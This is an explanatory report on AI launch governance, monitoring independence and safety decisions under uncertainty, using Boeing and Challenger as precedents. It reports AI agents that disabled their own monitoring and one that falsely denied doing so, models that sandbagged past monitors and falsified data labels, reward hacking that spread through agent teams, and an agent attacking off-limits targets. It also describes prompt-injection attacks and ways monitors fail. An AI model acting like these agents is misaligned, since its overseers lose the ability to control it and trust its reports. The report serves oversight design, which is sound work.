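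Much of the conflict between the two cases disappears if the rules for launching a system differ from those for stopping it. A company could require two signatures to launch Heron but let either signatory stop it alone. One person could then act quickly when something has gone wrong, which is when speed matters most. OpenAI already has a similar rule for monitoring, under which on-call teams are expected to pause suspicious activity that they cannot clear within 30 minutes. A company will sometimes need to release something quickly too, such as a repair to a broken safeguard, so it could name a deputy for the second signatory in advance.

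### What other companies have written down

In *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks*, Stelling, Murray and colleagues (2025) at SaferAI, an organisation that studies AI risk management, scored the frameworks of twelve companies. They used 65 weighted criteria adapted from industries such as aviation and nuclear power, and scored each company on each criterion from 0% (no mention of the practice) to 100% (exemplary). Firm promises scored higher than phrases like "may consider". One researcher first assessed the governance criteria, and two others reviewed all the scores.

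The median company scored 18% overall, and Anthropic scored highest, at 34%. Governance had the widest gap between the provisions companies had written and those they could easily copy from one another. The median governance score was 20%, but a company that adopted the best of the twelve companies' provisions on every point would have scored 75%.

Stelling and colleagues found that, within governance, the twelve companies did best at setting out how they make go/no-go decisions, with ten scoring at least 50%. Scores for escalation were more uneven. Five companies, including Google DeepMind, Meta and Microsoft, scored 10% or less, while the chip-maker NVIDIA scored highest at 75%, partly because it commits to regular drills that test its emergency plans. OpenAI, by contrast, gave safety drills a lower priority in April 2025 in favour of continuous attempts to break its own safeguards. Those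 attempts show whether a safeguard holds, but it takes a drill to test whether people know whom to call when one fails.

The next table combines those scores with what the study and the Future of Life Institute reported about who decides. The table describes policies from 2025, and at least Anthropic and Google DeepMind have since replaced theirs.

| Company | Who decides or approves | Go/no-go rules | Executive risk officer | Governance overall |
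|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | Chief executive and Responsible Scaling Officer | 75% | 75% | 49% |
| OpenAI | Chief executive or a designated person | 75% | 0% | 35% |
| Microsoft | Senior executives with delegated authority | 75% | 25% | 25% |
| Amazon | The framework sets out who decides and on what basis | 75% | 0% | 21% |
| Meta | A leadership team | 75% | 0% | 15% |
| Google DeepMind | Internal councils, such as its AGI Safety Council, approve the response to an alert threshold | At least 50% | 0% | 12% |

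Google DeepMind's entry comes from version 2.0 of its framework, which named the councils only as examples of "appropriate corporate governance bodies". A reader could not tell from this which council would handle a particular model, or whether one council could block what another had approved. Stelling and colleagues found it similarly unclear at most companies who had the final decision or a right of veto. Seven of the twelve companies scored 10% or less for having someone whose job was to challenge management's decisions.

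G42, an AI company in Abu Dhabi, had a more promising design. Its governance board consists of the chief responsible AI officer, the head of responsible AI, the head of technology risk and the general counsel, none of whom has a sales or product job. G42 scored 90% for having a management risk committee, while nearly all the other companies scored zero. The researchers disclosed that SaferAI had helped write G42's framework.

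The researchers scored companies on what they had promised rather than what they did, so a company with good habits and a short policy would score badly. Choosing between a score of 25% and 50% is also partly a matter of opinion, although the researchers published their reasons for all 780 scores so that others could check them.

For the question of who can refuse, a bigger limitation is that the study records whether a procedure exists, not whether it is good. OpenAI's Safety Advisory Group scored 90%, far above any other advisory body the researchers discussed, even though the chief executive can ignore it. That score is fair under the criterion, because the group is well defined and has clear duties. Similarly, a score of 75% for go/no-go rules means that a company has written down who decides, but that person may be the one who most wants to launch.

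Stelling and colleagues also could not tell whether Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Officer was a decision-maker or an independent check on decision-makers. Under Anthropic's current policy, the officer is a decision-maker who also interprets the policy, oversees the resources for carrying it out and receives reports of violations. An officer who approved a launch by interpreting a rule loosely could end up handling a complaint about that launch.

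### How staff can report a breach

Anthropic has partly dealt with that conflict. Its staff can report a suspected breach of the policy, anonymously or by name, to the Responsible Scaling Officer or to at least one executive who does not report to that officer, among others. If the complaint is about the officer, at least one recipient must be a member of the board. Anthropic promises to investigate promptly, document its findings and protect the person who made the report from retaliation.

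The board receives a quarterly update on all reports, including those the company could not substantiate, so management cannot hide a report from the board by deciding it has no merit. If the company substantiates a report that involves a material safety risk, it must tell the board promptly, but it can choose whether to tell the public.

At OpenAI, any employee can use the company's Raising Concerns Policy to report a possible violation of the Preparedness Framework or a problem with how the company implements it. OpenAI commits to tracking and investigating these reports and correcting any problems it confirms. The framework doesn't specify who receives the reports, and it has no equivalent of the quarterly update to the board.

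A reporting channel for breaches helps less when everybody has followed the rules. If the chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer complete every step and approve a model that a researcher believes is dangerous, they have not broken the policy. The researcher's better route is the staff review of the Risk Report, because criticism made there goes to the board and the Trust.

Staff also need to see the evidence. Until July 2026, Anthropic had to share its unredacted Risk Reports with all staff who held regular clearance. It now has to share them with at least 200 employees, and the rest get a version with minimal redactions. Anthropic explained that some information matters to the risk assessment but is too sensitive to circulate widely in a growing company. Restricting access is a reasonable precaution against leaks and spies, but it means fewer people can notice when a conclusion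 rests on weak evidence.

An employee whose concerns are not resolved inside Anthropic can speak publicly. The company has committed not to use non-disparagement agreements, which forbid people to criticise an employer, in a way that would discourage current or former staff from raising safety concerns. It also will not stop them from revealing that such an agreement exists.

Neither company's policy suspends a launch while the company investigates a report. An employee who reports a breach the day before release may not get an answer until customers are already using Heron.

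## Why should escalation not depend on the system under review?

An employee can report a breach only after noticing it. If Heron writes software overnight, the first account of what it did will probably be its own. Staff could save time by having Heron summarize every job and looking further only when it reports a problem, but escalation would then depend on the system they want to monitor.

People put a gate or an alarm around Heron in case Heron is faulty. A fault may affect Heron's reports about itself as well as its work, so an alarm that depends on those reports can fail when people need it, even if it seemed reliable while nothing was wrong.

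Some faults don't affect the accuracy of a model's reports. A model that is bad at arithmetic can still report accurately which files it opened. But to rely on Heron's reports, staff would have to know in advance which faults leave them accurate, and if they knew that much about Heron's faults, they would have little need for the alarm.

### Honest mistakes are enough

Suppose Heron deletes a folder of backups because it mistakes them for duplicates. It will then write in its summary that it deleted some duplicates. Heron need not intend to mislead anyone, since the same false belief led to both the deletion and the summary.

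An attacker can get a similar result by hiding instructions in a web page that Heron reads. The instructions could tell Heron to send data elsewhere and describe the job as routine. Developers have made this harder, but it still works sometimes. OpenAI reports that Gray Swan, a company that tests AI systems against attack, tried 1,810 such attacks on Astra. Gray Swan put the success rate at 8.5% when an attacker had 15 attempts at each scenario, down from 27% for GPT-5.6 Sol, an earlier OpenAI model.

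Heron could also deliberately conceal what it had done. Researchers disagree about how likely this is, but the possibility of an honest mistake is reason enough not to let Heron decide when to call for help. Deliberate concealment would be harder to detect, because asking a second question, worded differently, will often expose an honest mistake, while a model that is hiding something can give consistent false answers to both.

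### The Boeing 737 MAX

Two Boeing 737 MAX crashes involved faulty equipment that was incapable of deception. The aircraft crashed off Indonesia in October 2018 and in Ethiopia in March 2019, killing 346 people. In both crashes, flight-control software called MCAS repeatedly pushed the nose down because a sensor wrongly indicated that the nose was too high. The aircraft carried two of these sensors, but MCAS acted on only one at a time. Indonesian investigators listed this reliance on a single sensor among the factors that contributed to the first crash.

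An alert should have warned the crew that the two sensors disagreed, but Boeing's software had tied it to an optional display, so it didn't work on most of the aircraft. Before the 737 MAX returned to service, Boeing changed MCAS to compare both sensors and stay off if they differ too much.

The inquiries found a similar weakness in the aircraft's approval. The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), the US regulator, had delegated much of the certification to Boeing employees, who acted on its behalf while Boeing paid them. In September 2020, the transportation committee of the US House of Representatives reported that a Boeing test pilot in a 2012 simulator session took more than ten seconds to respond when MCAS activated wrongly, and found the result catastrophic. Some of the employees acting for the FAA knew this, but the committee found no evidence that any of them had told the FAA. An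 international panel of aviation authorities had already reported signs of undue pressure on staff in Boeing's certification unit.

The MCAS sensor failure supports only part of the argument, because MCAS was not judging its own safety. It shows that a system that uses only one source of information can't detect when that source is wrong, even if a second one is installed. The delegated certification is closer to what AI companies do, because the organisation that wanted the approval also controlled what information the approver received.

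The precedent has limits. Investigators also blamed maintenance errors and Boeing's assumptions about how fast pilots would react. The FAA had good reason to delegate certification work, since the manufacturer's engineers know the aircraft best, and flying became much safer during the decades it did so. Delegation becomes dangerous when the regulator has no other way to learn about problems with the aircraft.

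### What is a second check worth?

A second sensor would have helped on the 737 MAX, but a second check adds less protection than it seems to if one cause can disable both. Engineers call this a common-cause failure. Rausand, in *Common Cause Failures*, gives the example of two pressure sensors. Each can break down at random, but both will fail to detect a dangerous rise in pressure if someone calibrates them wrongly or if solids block the pipe connection they share. To find such causes, Rausand advises looking for what the parts have in common, such as their design, software, staff, procedures or location.

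The usual way to quantify this is the beta-factor model, which the engineer Karl Fleming introduced in the 1970s. *Per-State Signatures and Mean Time-to-Failure* (2026) describes it as still the default in standards such as IEC 61508, which covers electronic safety systems. The model divides each component's failures into independent ones and ones caused by events that disable the whole group. The beta factor, β, is the fraction caused by these shared events.

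The same idea carries over, roughly, to checks on Heron. If each of two checks misses a fault with probability p, the chance that both miss it is about

βp + ((1 − β)p)².

The first term counts failures with a shared cause, and the second counts failures that coincide by chance. Suppose each check misses 10% of faults. If the checks fail independently, only 1% of faults get past both (0.1 × 0.1). If a fifth of each check's failures have a cause shared with the other, 2% of faults get past both for that reason and another 0.64% by coincidence (0.08 × 0.08), or about 2.6% in all. If every failure has a shared cause, 10% get past both, and the second check adds nothing.

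| Share of failures with a common cause (β) | Two checks both miss | Three checks all miss |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1% | 0.1% |
| 0.1 | 1.8% | 1.1% |
| 0.2 | 2.6% | 2.1% |
| 0.5 | 5.3% | 5.0% |
| 1 | 10% | 10% |

Adding a third similar check barely helps when β is 0.2, because the 2% from shared causes remains however many similar checks the company adds. If the checks were independent, a third would cut the misses to a tenth.

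A less accurate check can be the better choice. A crude monitor that misses 20% of faults but fails independently of Heron's own reports would leave 2% of faults missed by both (0.1 × 0.2). A better monitor that misses only 10%, but shares half its failures with Heron's reports, would leave 5.3%.

*Quantitative Evaluation of Common Cause Failures* (2022) describes a scoring method used to estimate β for digital controls in nuclear plants. Engineers grade the equipment on eight criteria, and the resulting β ranges from 0.001 to 0.3, so the 0.2 in the example is towards the high end for nuclear equipment. Two copies of one AI model share the same training and the same gaps in it, so their β could well be above 0.3.

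### AI judges make the same mistakes

AI companies often have one model check another's work. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) measured how often two models chose the same wrong answer on multiple-choice questions that both got wrong. Errors were substantially more alike when the models shared a developer or base architecture, and when both were individually accurate. *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight* (2025) used a different measure, which also adjusts for the models' accuracy, and found that errors became more similar as models became more capable. This is a problem because a company would naturally choose its most capable model as the monitor.

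AI judges also tend to favour answers from models that resemble them, which *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight* calls affinity bias. If Heron marked its own answers, the judge and the candidate would be identical.

Switching to another type of judge may not help much. *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* (2026) compared ordinary language models with cheaper, faster judges called decision models. The language models repeated nearly all the confident errors of one decision model, even when the researchers warned them about its suspected weaknesses and set them to high effort. Shared training, unwritten marking conventions, or disagreement among the human markers could explain this, but the data could not separate these causes.

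When two models agree, nobody gets an alert, so shared errors are hard to find. *Decomposing and Detecting Shared Error Across Models* (2026) addressed this by pairing each claim with its logical opposite, so that exactly one of the two is true. A model that accepts both must be wrong about one of them, and researchers can see this without knowing which claim is false. The test works only for questions that divide cleanly into a claim and its opposite.

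These studies all used fixed questions or marking tasks, so they don't give a value of β for Heron and a live monitor. They are still good evidence against treating two AI checks as independent.

### Models that recognise a test

If a model recognises a safety test and behaves differently because of it, the score becomes closer to a self-report, even though people design the test and decide how to score it. The Decoder, a technology news site, described an early sign of this in 2025. OpenAI and Apollo Research, an organisation that tests models for deception, had tried training methods to stop models from covertly pursuing hidden goals. They found signs that the models were aware of the testing, which cast doubt on the results.

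Apollo tested a near-final version of Astra over three days in six artificial environments, and checked the model's written reasoning for signs of awareness that it was being evaluated. At one high reasoning setting, these signs appeared in 41.1% of Astra's samples, compared with 27.7% of GPT-5.5's. At Astra's maximum setting, they appeared in 50.6%.

In one of Apollo's tasks, Astra falsified data labels in 17 of 10,000 runs, while GPT-5.6 Sol had done so in 36 of 100. Apollo concluded that low rates of misbehaviour were not substantial evidence about whether Astra was aligned with its developers' intentions, because rates of awareness were high and the testing period was short. In some of the runs with follow-up questions, Astra also repeated its false claims to a person or held back a correction, so asking the model what it had done would not have been a reliable way to find the false labels.

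In a more realistic test, OpenAI had Astra and GPT-5.6 Sol continue 54,218 past coding tasks from inside the company, using simulated tools. Astra's reasoning showed awareness of being evaluated in 9.6% of the tasks and GPT-5.6 Sol's in 2.8%. OpenAI's monitor flagged Astra 34 times for serious misbehaviour and GPT-5.6 Sol 73 times. When OpenAI excluded every task in which either model had shown awareness, Astra still had about 57% fewer of these flags. This is decent evidence that Astra's better behaviour was not just a response to being tested, but OpenAI could exclude only the tasks in which a model had put its awareness into words.

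A model can also score low on purpose (sandbagging). When OpenAI told Astra to sandbag, the model evaded monitors designed to detect it. OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) cautions that such findings come largely from tests in which the company instructed the model to evade monitoring, so they show that the model can do this but not that it tends to. The ability alone is a problem for capability thresholds. Testers can set a threshold lower to allow for capabilities they failed to elicit, but they can't work out how much lower it should be if the model is deliberately underperforming.

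### Agents that switched off their monitors

In October 2026, OpenAI disclosed that its agents had weakened their own monitoring in two cases that month, both during routine coding work (ABC News, *OpenAI says its AI agents disabled their own monitoring*, 2026). On 3 October, an agent making a repair disabled automatic alerts to OpenAI's security team. It had earlier been told not to send messages while searching a workplace chat, and it took this as a reason to silence the alerts too. In the other case, which OpenAI discovered on 6 October, an agent removed the monitoring from a program it was moving, then told the user that it had not.

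Both agents had considered whether to keep the safeguards, and both had read ordinary instructions as permission to weaken them. OpenAI suggested that this might be a "benign" kind of over-persistence, but said it did not yet have a "satisfying explanation". The Korea Times' *OpenAI says its AI agents disabled their own safety monitors* (2026) reports that OpenAI had seen several other cases of agents launching software with monitoring switched off. The first agent ran on GPT-6.1 Sol and the second on Astra. Before releasing Astra, OpenAI had tested extensively whether it respected restrictions.

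The repair job looks like an honest misreading of an instruction. The false denial is harder to classify, because the agent may have lost track of what it had changed or may have been covering it up. Either way, a user who relied on the agent's word would have believed that the monitor was still running, so the reason for the denial makes little difference to how an alarm should be designed.

These incidents are also relevant to monitors that never consult Heron, because such a monitor is still not independent if Heron has permission to change its settings. OpenAI says it is making monitoring harder for its models to disable.

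### Cheating that spreads between agents

Companies now run AI agents in teams. Vaid (2026), in *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking*, tested how far each agent can be counted as a separate check on the others. The study ran 17 experiments with 20,111 agents, and Vaid fixed the design and predictions before each one. The agents had to solve programming problems that each included a faulty test, which every correct program failed. They were forbidden to game the tests and told to stop and explain if they couldn't complete the task. Vaid counted an agent as cheating if its program passed the faulty test anyway.

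Agents working alone cheated 7% of the time. In teams, agents could read a record of their teammates' work, with a label showing whether an automatic check had accepted it. Of the agents that saw the check had accepted a teammate's cheat, 94% cheated too, compared with 4% of those that saw only honest work. Vaid also built networks of 256 agents. Each agent could see the work of six neighbours, and one planted agent in each network always cheated. Agents with a cheating neighbour cheated 44% of the time, compared with 2% for the others.

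Five copies of Heron that approve one another's work therefore provide less assurance than five independent checks. The beta-factor calculation treats β as fixed, but a shared record of accepted work could raise it from one day to the next. Because of that record, a company that tests Heron alone may also misjudge how it behaves in a team.

In one experiment that gives some support to the other side, Vaid used the same model for the AI reviewer as for the agents it reviewed, and the reviewer approved only 1 of 172 cheats. So a model can be good at spotting its own kind of misconduct, at least when its only job is to look for it. However, 59 of the 172 agents that then saw the cheat also cheated, although nearly all of them saw it marked as rejected. Even if Heron is strict as a reviewer, a company can't infer that it will follow the same rules as a worker.

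The numbers depend heavily on the set-up. Vaid planted the first cheat in most of the experiments, every task was a programming problem with one faulty test, and most of the agents ran on a single OpenAI model. The one Anthropic model in the study, Claude Opus 5.5, reported the faulty test in all 84 cases in which it could see an accepted cheat. Language models also made the final decision on which submissions counted as cheating, though they applied a narrow definition and were not told which condition an agent had been in.

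### People cannot read everything

The practical objection to all this is that there are too many tasks for people to read. At five minutes each, reading the 54,218 tasks in OpenAI's replay would take one person about 4,500 hours, or more than two years of full-time work. Companies run far more tasks than that, at all hours. AI therefore has to do most of the reading, and the best reader may well be the newest model, which is often the one under review.

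In its Responsible Scaling Policy, Anthropic plans to collect logs of all its critical development work and have AI search them for, among other things, worrying behaviour by AI systems. Anthropic also warns that AI systems may come to do much of the research behind risk assessments, and that anyone analysing the threat from AI should then consider carefully whether AI systems have manipulated much of the key evidence.

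The objection shows that a company can't keep AI out of monitoring, but the company only needs an alarm that can still go off when Heron is wrong. It can have a different model read Heron's logs, deny Heron permission to alter the logs or the monitor, and have people read a small random sample of jobs, including ones that set off no alarm.

A company can also measure how much two checks have in common by planting faults and counting what gets past them. If it plants 1,000 faults and each check misses 100, about 10 should get past both if the checks are independent. If 26 do, then β, the share of each check's misses that come from a shared cause, is about 0.2. OpenAI already uses invented cases to test whether its monitor catches the most serious kind of misbehaviour. However, planted faults may be easier to catch than real ones, especially if the people who plant them have the same blind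 spots as the people who built the monitor.

Review that doesn't depend on the system can also miss information. OpenAI compared monitors that read only a model's reasoning, only its actions, or both. A monitor that reads the reasoning depends partly on what the model writes, and OpenAI found that Astra was less likely than GPT-5.6 Sol to write anything incriminating. Actions are harder to disguise, and OpenAI's tests indicate that a monitor could flag many highly destructive ones without seeing the reasoning. But if a model does badly on a test, its actions alone may not reveal whether it lacked the ability or underperformed on purpose. It seems right to monitor both, as OpenAI does for Astra, and to treat harmless-looking reasoning as only weak evidence that the model did nothing wrong.

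### A one-way rule

Heron's own warnings are worth using because it may detect that it has overstepped before any monitor does. When the UK's AI Security Institute tested Astra on difficult simulated hacking exercises, the model sometimes attacked targets that were off limits. It often tried to request the user's permission first (81%), but sometimes went ahead after only automated replies (27%). The requests would have been valuable to anyone reading them, but nothing required the model to wait for an answer.

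Vaid's experiments also show that warnings can work, but that they work much better before the system accepts a cheat than after. With no warning, 54 of 84 agents copied an unlabelled cheat. After an honest agent posted a warning in the team's chat, 18 of 84 did. In another experiment, 20% of agents cheated after a warning about an unlabelled cheat, but 82% did if the system had already accepted the cheat.

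This suggests a one-way rule: the system under review may raise an alarm but never clear one. Suppose Heron carries out 100 harmful jobs and 10,000 harmless ones. A separate monitor flags 90 of the harmful jobs and 100 of the harmless ones. Heron's own warnings catch 3 of the 10 harmful jobs that the monitor missed and add 50 false alarms. If staff also let Heron explain away the monitor's alarms, it clears 90 of the 100 false ones but also 18 of the 90 real ones.

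| Rule | Harmful jobs that reach a person | Alarms that people must check |
|---|---|---|
| Monitor only | 90 | 190 |
| Heron may raise alarms but not clear them | 93 | 243 |
| Heron may raise alarms and clear them | 75 | 135 |

Letting Heron clear alarms would save people 108 checks and let 18 more harmful jobs through, or one for every six checks saved. Few companies would knowingly make that trade, but it is tempting because staff notice the saving every day, while nobody sees the missed jobs until something goes wrong. If there were far more false alarms for each real one, the saving would be larger and the temptation stronger. A better monitor would reduce that temptation without letting Heron clear alarms.

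The rule needs some care, because a system can clear an alarm in several ways without appearing to. If a release form says that Heron reported no concerns, and the decider counts this in favour of release, Heron has helped to clear itself. If Heron ranks the alarms, one that it puts at the bottom of a list of 243 may never be read. A system that can switch off its monitor can in effect clear every future alarm, as in the October cases.

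Heron can still help people clear an alarm, for example by pointing to a log entry showing that it had permission for an action. This is fine if separate software wrote the log and a person looks at the entry, because that person is then relying on the log and not on Heron's claim. The same should apply to the staff OpenAI pages about suspicious activity.

The rule allows Heron to raise alarms, which also carries a risk. A faulty Heron could raise so many that people stop reading them, or raise one to stop work that would have led to its correction. So a warning from Heron should normally bring in a person, who decides whether anything stops. Staff should treat a sudden flood of warnings as a reason to examine Heron, and shouldn't mute it.

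### Product teams that judge their own launch

The argument also applies to people. If the team that built Heron overlooked a way to misuse it when they designed the safeguards, they will probably overlook it again when they judge whether the safeguards are good enough, even if they are honest and more expert than any of their colleagues. A launch bonus or a promised date makes this problem worse, but neither causes it.

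The one-way rule applies here with little change. The product team may hold its own launch at any time, and nobody should need to review that decision. But the team may not clear a concern someone else raised, waive a failed test, or change the pass mark after seeing the score. A named decision-maker outside the team makes those decisions and records the reasons. The team still supplies most of the evidence, since nobody else knows the product as well. Boeing's engineers were the right people to explain MCAS to the regulator, but the regulator needed another way to learn what they had left out.

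Moving the decision to another department gives the reviewer a different manager, but the reviewer may still inherit errors from the team's own tests, just as two signatories may if they rely on the same Capabilities Report. The reviewer needs to run at least a few tests from scratch. An outside assessor who does so may share fewer assumptions with the team.

An organisation that buys an AI product is in a similar position, because the seller's assurances come from the party under review. A small firm can't repeat the seller's safety testing, but before the product goes live, it can ask someone who did not choose it to try it on twenty of the firm's own difficult cases. The firm can also give that person the right to send the decision back for reconsideration.

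## What should happen by default when the safety evidence is missing?

Sending a decision back for more evidence helps only if somebody can produce the evidence. The seller of an AI product may have a suitable test that it never ran, or nobody may have invented one. If the release form records both cases as "unknown", whoever makes the decision can't tell whether waiting would help.

### Four ways of not knowing

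Suppose the decider asks whether Heron could help an amateur make a biological weapon, and the team doesn't know.

The team may simply not have run the test. This is the easiest gap to close, so Heron should wait while they run it. The decider should also ask why nobody ran it, because a team that expects a bad result can avoid it by not testing. Sometimes there is a good reason. For example, version 2.2 of Anthropic's policy, which took effect in May 2025 and which the company has since replaced, let an earlier result stand unless the new model was "notably more capable". A model met that description if it was at least four times ahead in effective compute (a measure of scale that also counts better methods) on automated tests, or if six months' worth of fine-tuning and similar improvements had built up.

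Or the team may have run a test that doesn't answer the question. Doctronic, a health technology company whose AI renews prescriptions in Utah, gave the state's regulators its own data on 500 urgent care cases. According to IT Brief UK, the AI's treatment plan matched the physicians' in 99.2% of cases. But a patient with a new sore throat poses a different problem from one who has taken the same blood-pressure pill for three years, so the result is weaker evidence about renewals than it looks. The remedy is to repeat the test on the right cases. Meanwhile, a bad result from a poor test can still count against a system, because better testers would get at least as much out of the system.

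Results can also conflict. Heron might exceed the trigger on an automated test while experts who attack it by hand get nothing useful. Averaging the two results makes little sense if the tests measure different things, so the team should look for the reason they disagree. It may be mundane. For example, whether Astra crossed the threshold on one biology test depended on how OpenAI scored refusals. Until the team finds the reason, the decider should go by the more worrying result if a false alarm would do much less harm than a missed danger.

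The hardest case is when no adequate test exists. Nobody can quickly test how Heron would behave after a year in charge of a company's servers, so holding it "until it passes" would mean holding it indefinitely without anyone having decided to. One partial remedy is to test an easier ability that the model would need first. Anthropic's version 2.2 used software engineering tasks that take two to eight hours. If a model couldn't do a wide range of these on its own, the company considered that enough evidence that the model hadn't reached the thresholds for automated AI research. This works only until a model passes the easier test. After that, the decision has to depend on safeguards and limits that would be good enough whatever the missing test would have shown.

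Ziosi and colleagues make a related distinction in their survey of risk management. Some problems persist because scientists haven't agreed on a method, and others because organisations haven't applied a method that everyone accepts. A deadline is likely to fix only the second kind.

### Four defaults

An organisation can choose among four default actions. They differ mainly in who has to find the missing evidence.

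| Default | What happens to Heron | Who has to produce evidence | When it goes wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hold | It stays unreleased | The team, before any launch | Nobody can produce the evidence, and a harmless system sits idle |
| Treat the threshold as crossed | It may launch with the safeguards for a dangerous model | The team, to show that the safeguards work or that Heron doesn't need them | The safeguards are too weak or don't exist yet |
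| Release narrowly, then widen | A few users get it, and more follow as results come in | The team, before each step | The harm is too rare to appear in a small group |
| Proceed and watch | Everyone gets it while staff monitor | Whoever suspects harm | The harm is fast or permanent |

Under version 2.2 of Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy, if the company could not show that a model was far enough below a capability threshold, it would "act as though the model has surpassed the Capability Threshold". It did this with Claude Opus 4 in May 2025. This default is attractive because doubt requires the company to add safeguards but not to stop its work, so staff have less reason to play the doubt down.

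The weakness is at the top of the scale. Anthropic also had to confirm that the model did not need the next level of protection, so the same question came up again one level higher. For a model that could substantially help a state's weapons programme, Anthropic expected in version 2.2 to require safeguards it had not yet described. A company that can't rule out a threshold like that has no written safeguards to apply, and must either hold the model back or improvise.

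On hacking, the same document came closer to "proceed and watch". It set no threshold, and promised expert advice and testing either before or after deployment.

Holding the release is the natural default when a test exists and the team could run it soon. If the test was poor or the results conflict, it is often better to treat the threshold as crossed, because good safeguards make it less important whether it really was. If no test exists, a narrow release can supply some evidence, provided that any harm would be small at first and easy to see. Biological weapons don't meet that condition, and the company would learn very little about the next hundred thousand users from a hundred vetted users who make no weapon. Going ahead and monitoring the system is suitable when the possible harms are slow, visible and reversible, such as an email assistant annoying customers. People must also be able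 to stop the system, and they may not have tested whether they can.

### Challenger and the burden of proof

On the evening of 27 January 1986, engineers at Morton Thiokol, which made the space shuttle's booster rockets, advised NASA not to launch Challenger the next morning. They feared that cold would make the rubber rings in the boosters' joints too stiff to seal them. No shuttle had flown with joints colder than 53°F (12°C), and the engineers expected these joints to be around freezing. NASA managers disputed the reasoning, and Thiokol's managers then overruled their engineers and recommended a launch. A joint failed, and Challenger broke apart 73 seconds into its flight, killing all seven people aboard.

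Roger Boisjoly, one of the engineers, told the presidential commission on the accident that the meeting had reversed the usual burden of proof. A contractor normally had to show that its equipment was ready to fly, but that night the engineers in effect had to prove that flying was unsafe, and they couldn't.

The engineers' evidence was conflicting. The rings had been damaged on the coldest flight, but also on one at 75°F, so temperature did not seem to explain the damage. The commission later compared the flights that had ring damage with those that had none, which the engineers' argument had largely left out. All four flights at 63°F or below had shown heat damage to the rings, compared with three of the 20 flights at 66°F or above. The data for a much stronger warning already existed, but nobody had put it together, and that was hard to do in a few hours on the night before a launch.

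None of this would have mattered much under the usual burden of proof, which would have required NASA to have evidence that the joints would seal near freezing. That evidence would have been hard to find because no flight had taken place anywhere close to that temperature, so the missing data would have supported a delay instead of a launch.

In *The Challenger Launch Decision* (1996), the sociologist Diane Vaughan gave a more forgiving account of the managers. NASA expected engineers to support every recommendation with numbers, but the Thiokol engineers based their request for a new temperature limit on a few data points and their own judgement. In her view, the managers thought they were being as rigorous as usual. If she is right, an organisation can't rely on careful people to require proof of safety when they are under pressure. It needs a rule, written beforehand, that forbids a launch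 outside tested conditions unless someone shows that it is safe.

If the whole burden of proof falls on the people who want to launch, anyone with a vague doubt could block Heron forever, because nobody can prove that it is harmless in every possible use. Two limits address most of this problem. The objector should have to describe a plausible way for the harm to happen, as Boisjoly could, and the organisation should set in advance how much evidence will answer the objection. The team then has to produce that evidence.

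### What is a test worth?

A burden of proof determines who must find the evidence, but not whether the evidence is worth gathering. Suppose there is a 2% chance that Heron is dangerous, and that if it is, releasing it without safeguards would do 1,000 units of harm. Full safeguards cost 10 units and, for simplicity, prevent all the harm. A test costs 1 unit and is right 90% of the time, whether or not Heron is dangerous.

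An unguarded release has an expected cost of 20 (0.02 × 1,000). Safeguards cost 10 whatever Heron is like. If the company tests first and adds safeguards only when the test flags Heron, it faces three costs:

- It pays 1 for the test.
- The test flags Heron 11.6% of the time, made up of 1.8% when Heron is dangerous (0.02 × 0.9) and 9.8% when it is harmless (0.98 × 0.1). The safeguards then cost 1.16 on average (0.116 × 10).
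- The test misses a dangerous Heron 0.2% of the time (0.02 × 0.1), which costs 2 on average (0.002 × 1,000).

The total is 4.16, less than half the price of going straight to safeguards.

The test is valuable because its result changes what the company should do. Safeguards are worth buying when the chance of danger is above 1%, since their price is 1% of 1,000. A flag raises the chance from 2% to about 15.5%, and a clean result lowers it to about 0.2%. If both results left the chance above 1%, the company would buy the safeguards either way, and the test would be a waste of money for this decision.

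All this depends on the test being as good as people think. If testers missed a dangerous model 64% of the time, as in the worst case of the earlier trigger example, testing first would have an expected loss of about 14.9, which is worse than skipping the test and applying safeguards. Testing first becomes the worse choice once the miss rate exceeds about 40%. A company that trusts a poor test may therefore be worse off than one that has run no test.

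### When the harm is permanent, or the 2% is a guess

Irreversible harm is often larger because it continues. If the harm were 10,000 instead of 1,000, testing first would cost about 22, while safeguards would still cost 10. If the harm is above about 3,900, the company should apply the safeguards even if the test finds no problem.

Permanence also prevents the company from limiting harm by monitoring Heron after release. Suppose the original harm of 1,000 builds up evenly over ten months, and monitoring that costs 1 always reveals it by the end of the first month. The company can release Heron unguarded and withdraw it after 100 units of harm if it proves dangerous. The expected cost is 3 (1 + 0.02 × 100), which is lower than even the expected cost of testing first. But if the harm happens all at once, or the company has published Heron's weights, monitoring can reveal the harm but not limit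 it, and the expected cost of the same plan rises to 21 (1 + 0.02 × 1,000).

The 2% is harder to defend than any other number in the example, so it is worth seeing how much depends on it.

| Chance that Heron is dangerous | Unguarded release | Safeguards | Test first |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 1 | 10 | 2.1 |
| 0.5% | 5 | 10 | 2.5 |
| 2% | 20 | 10 | 4.2 |
| 7.4% | 74 | 10 | 10 |
| 20% | 200 | 10 | 23.6 |

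Testing first is the cheapest choice when the probability is between about 0.2% and 7.4%, so the guess can be quite wrong without changing the decision. But people's uncertainty may be wider than that range. Someone who thinks 0.2%, 2% and 20% are equally likely should use their average, 7.4%, rather than the middle figure. At that probability, testing first and applying safeguards cost the same. Uncertainty about the probability favours safeguards here because the high guess raises the average far more than the low guess reduces it.

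For a harm that nobody has ever seen, even those three figures may be invented. An organisation can still work backwards from the 7.4% threshold, asking whether anyone will sign a statement that the probability of harm is below it, and on what grounds. If nobody will, the organisation should apply the safeguards.

### Delay has victims too

Environmental lawmakers faced the same problem decades ago. In the 1992 Rio Declaration, governments agreed that a lack of full scientific certainty should not be a reason to postpone cost-effective measures against threats of serious or irreversible damage. This is the best-known form of the precautionary principle, and it is fairly mild because it lets governments act without proof but doesn't tell them to ban anything. In the 1998 Wingspread Statement, a group of scientists, lawyers and campaigners went further and placed the burden of proof on whoever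 proposes an activity.

Cass Sunstein, a legal scholar, argued in *Laws of Fear* (2005) that the strong form of the precautionary principle rules out every option, including inaction. If a regulator holds back a drug until its maker proves it safe, some patients die whom the drug could have saved. If a government blocks nuclear power, people may breathe more smoke from coal. Sunstein thought the principle seems to give guidance only because people notice some risks and overlook others.

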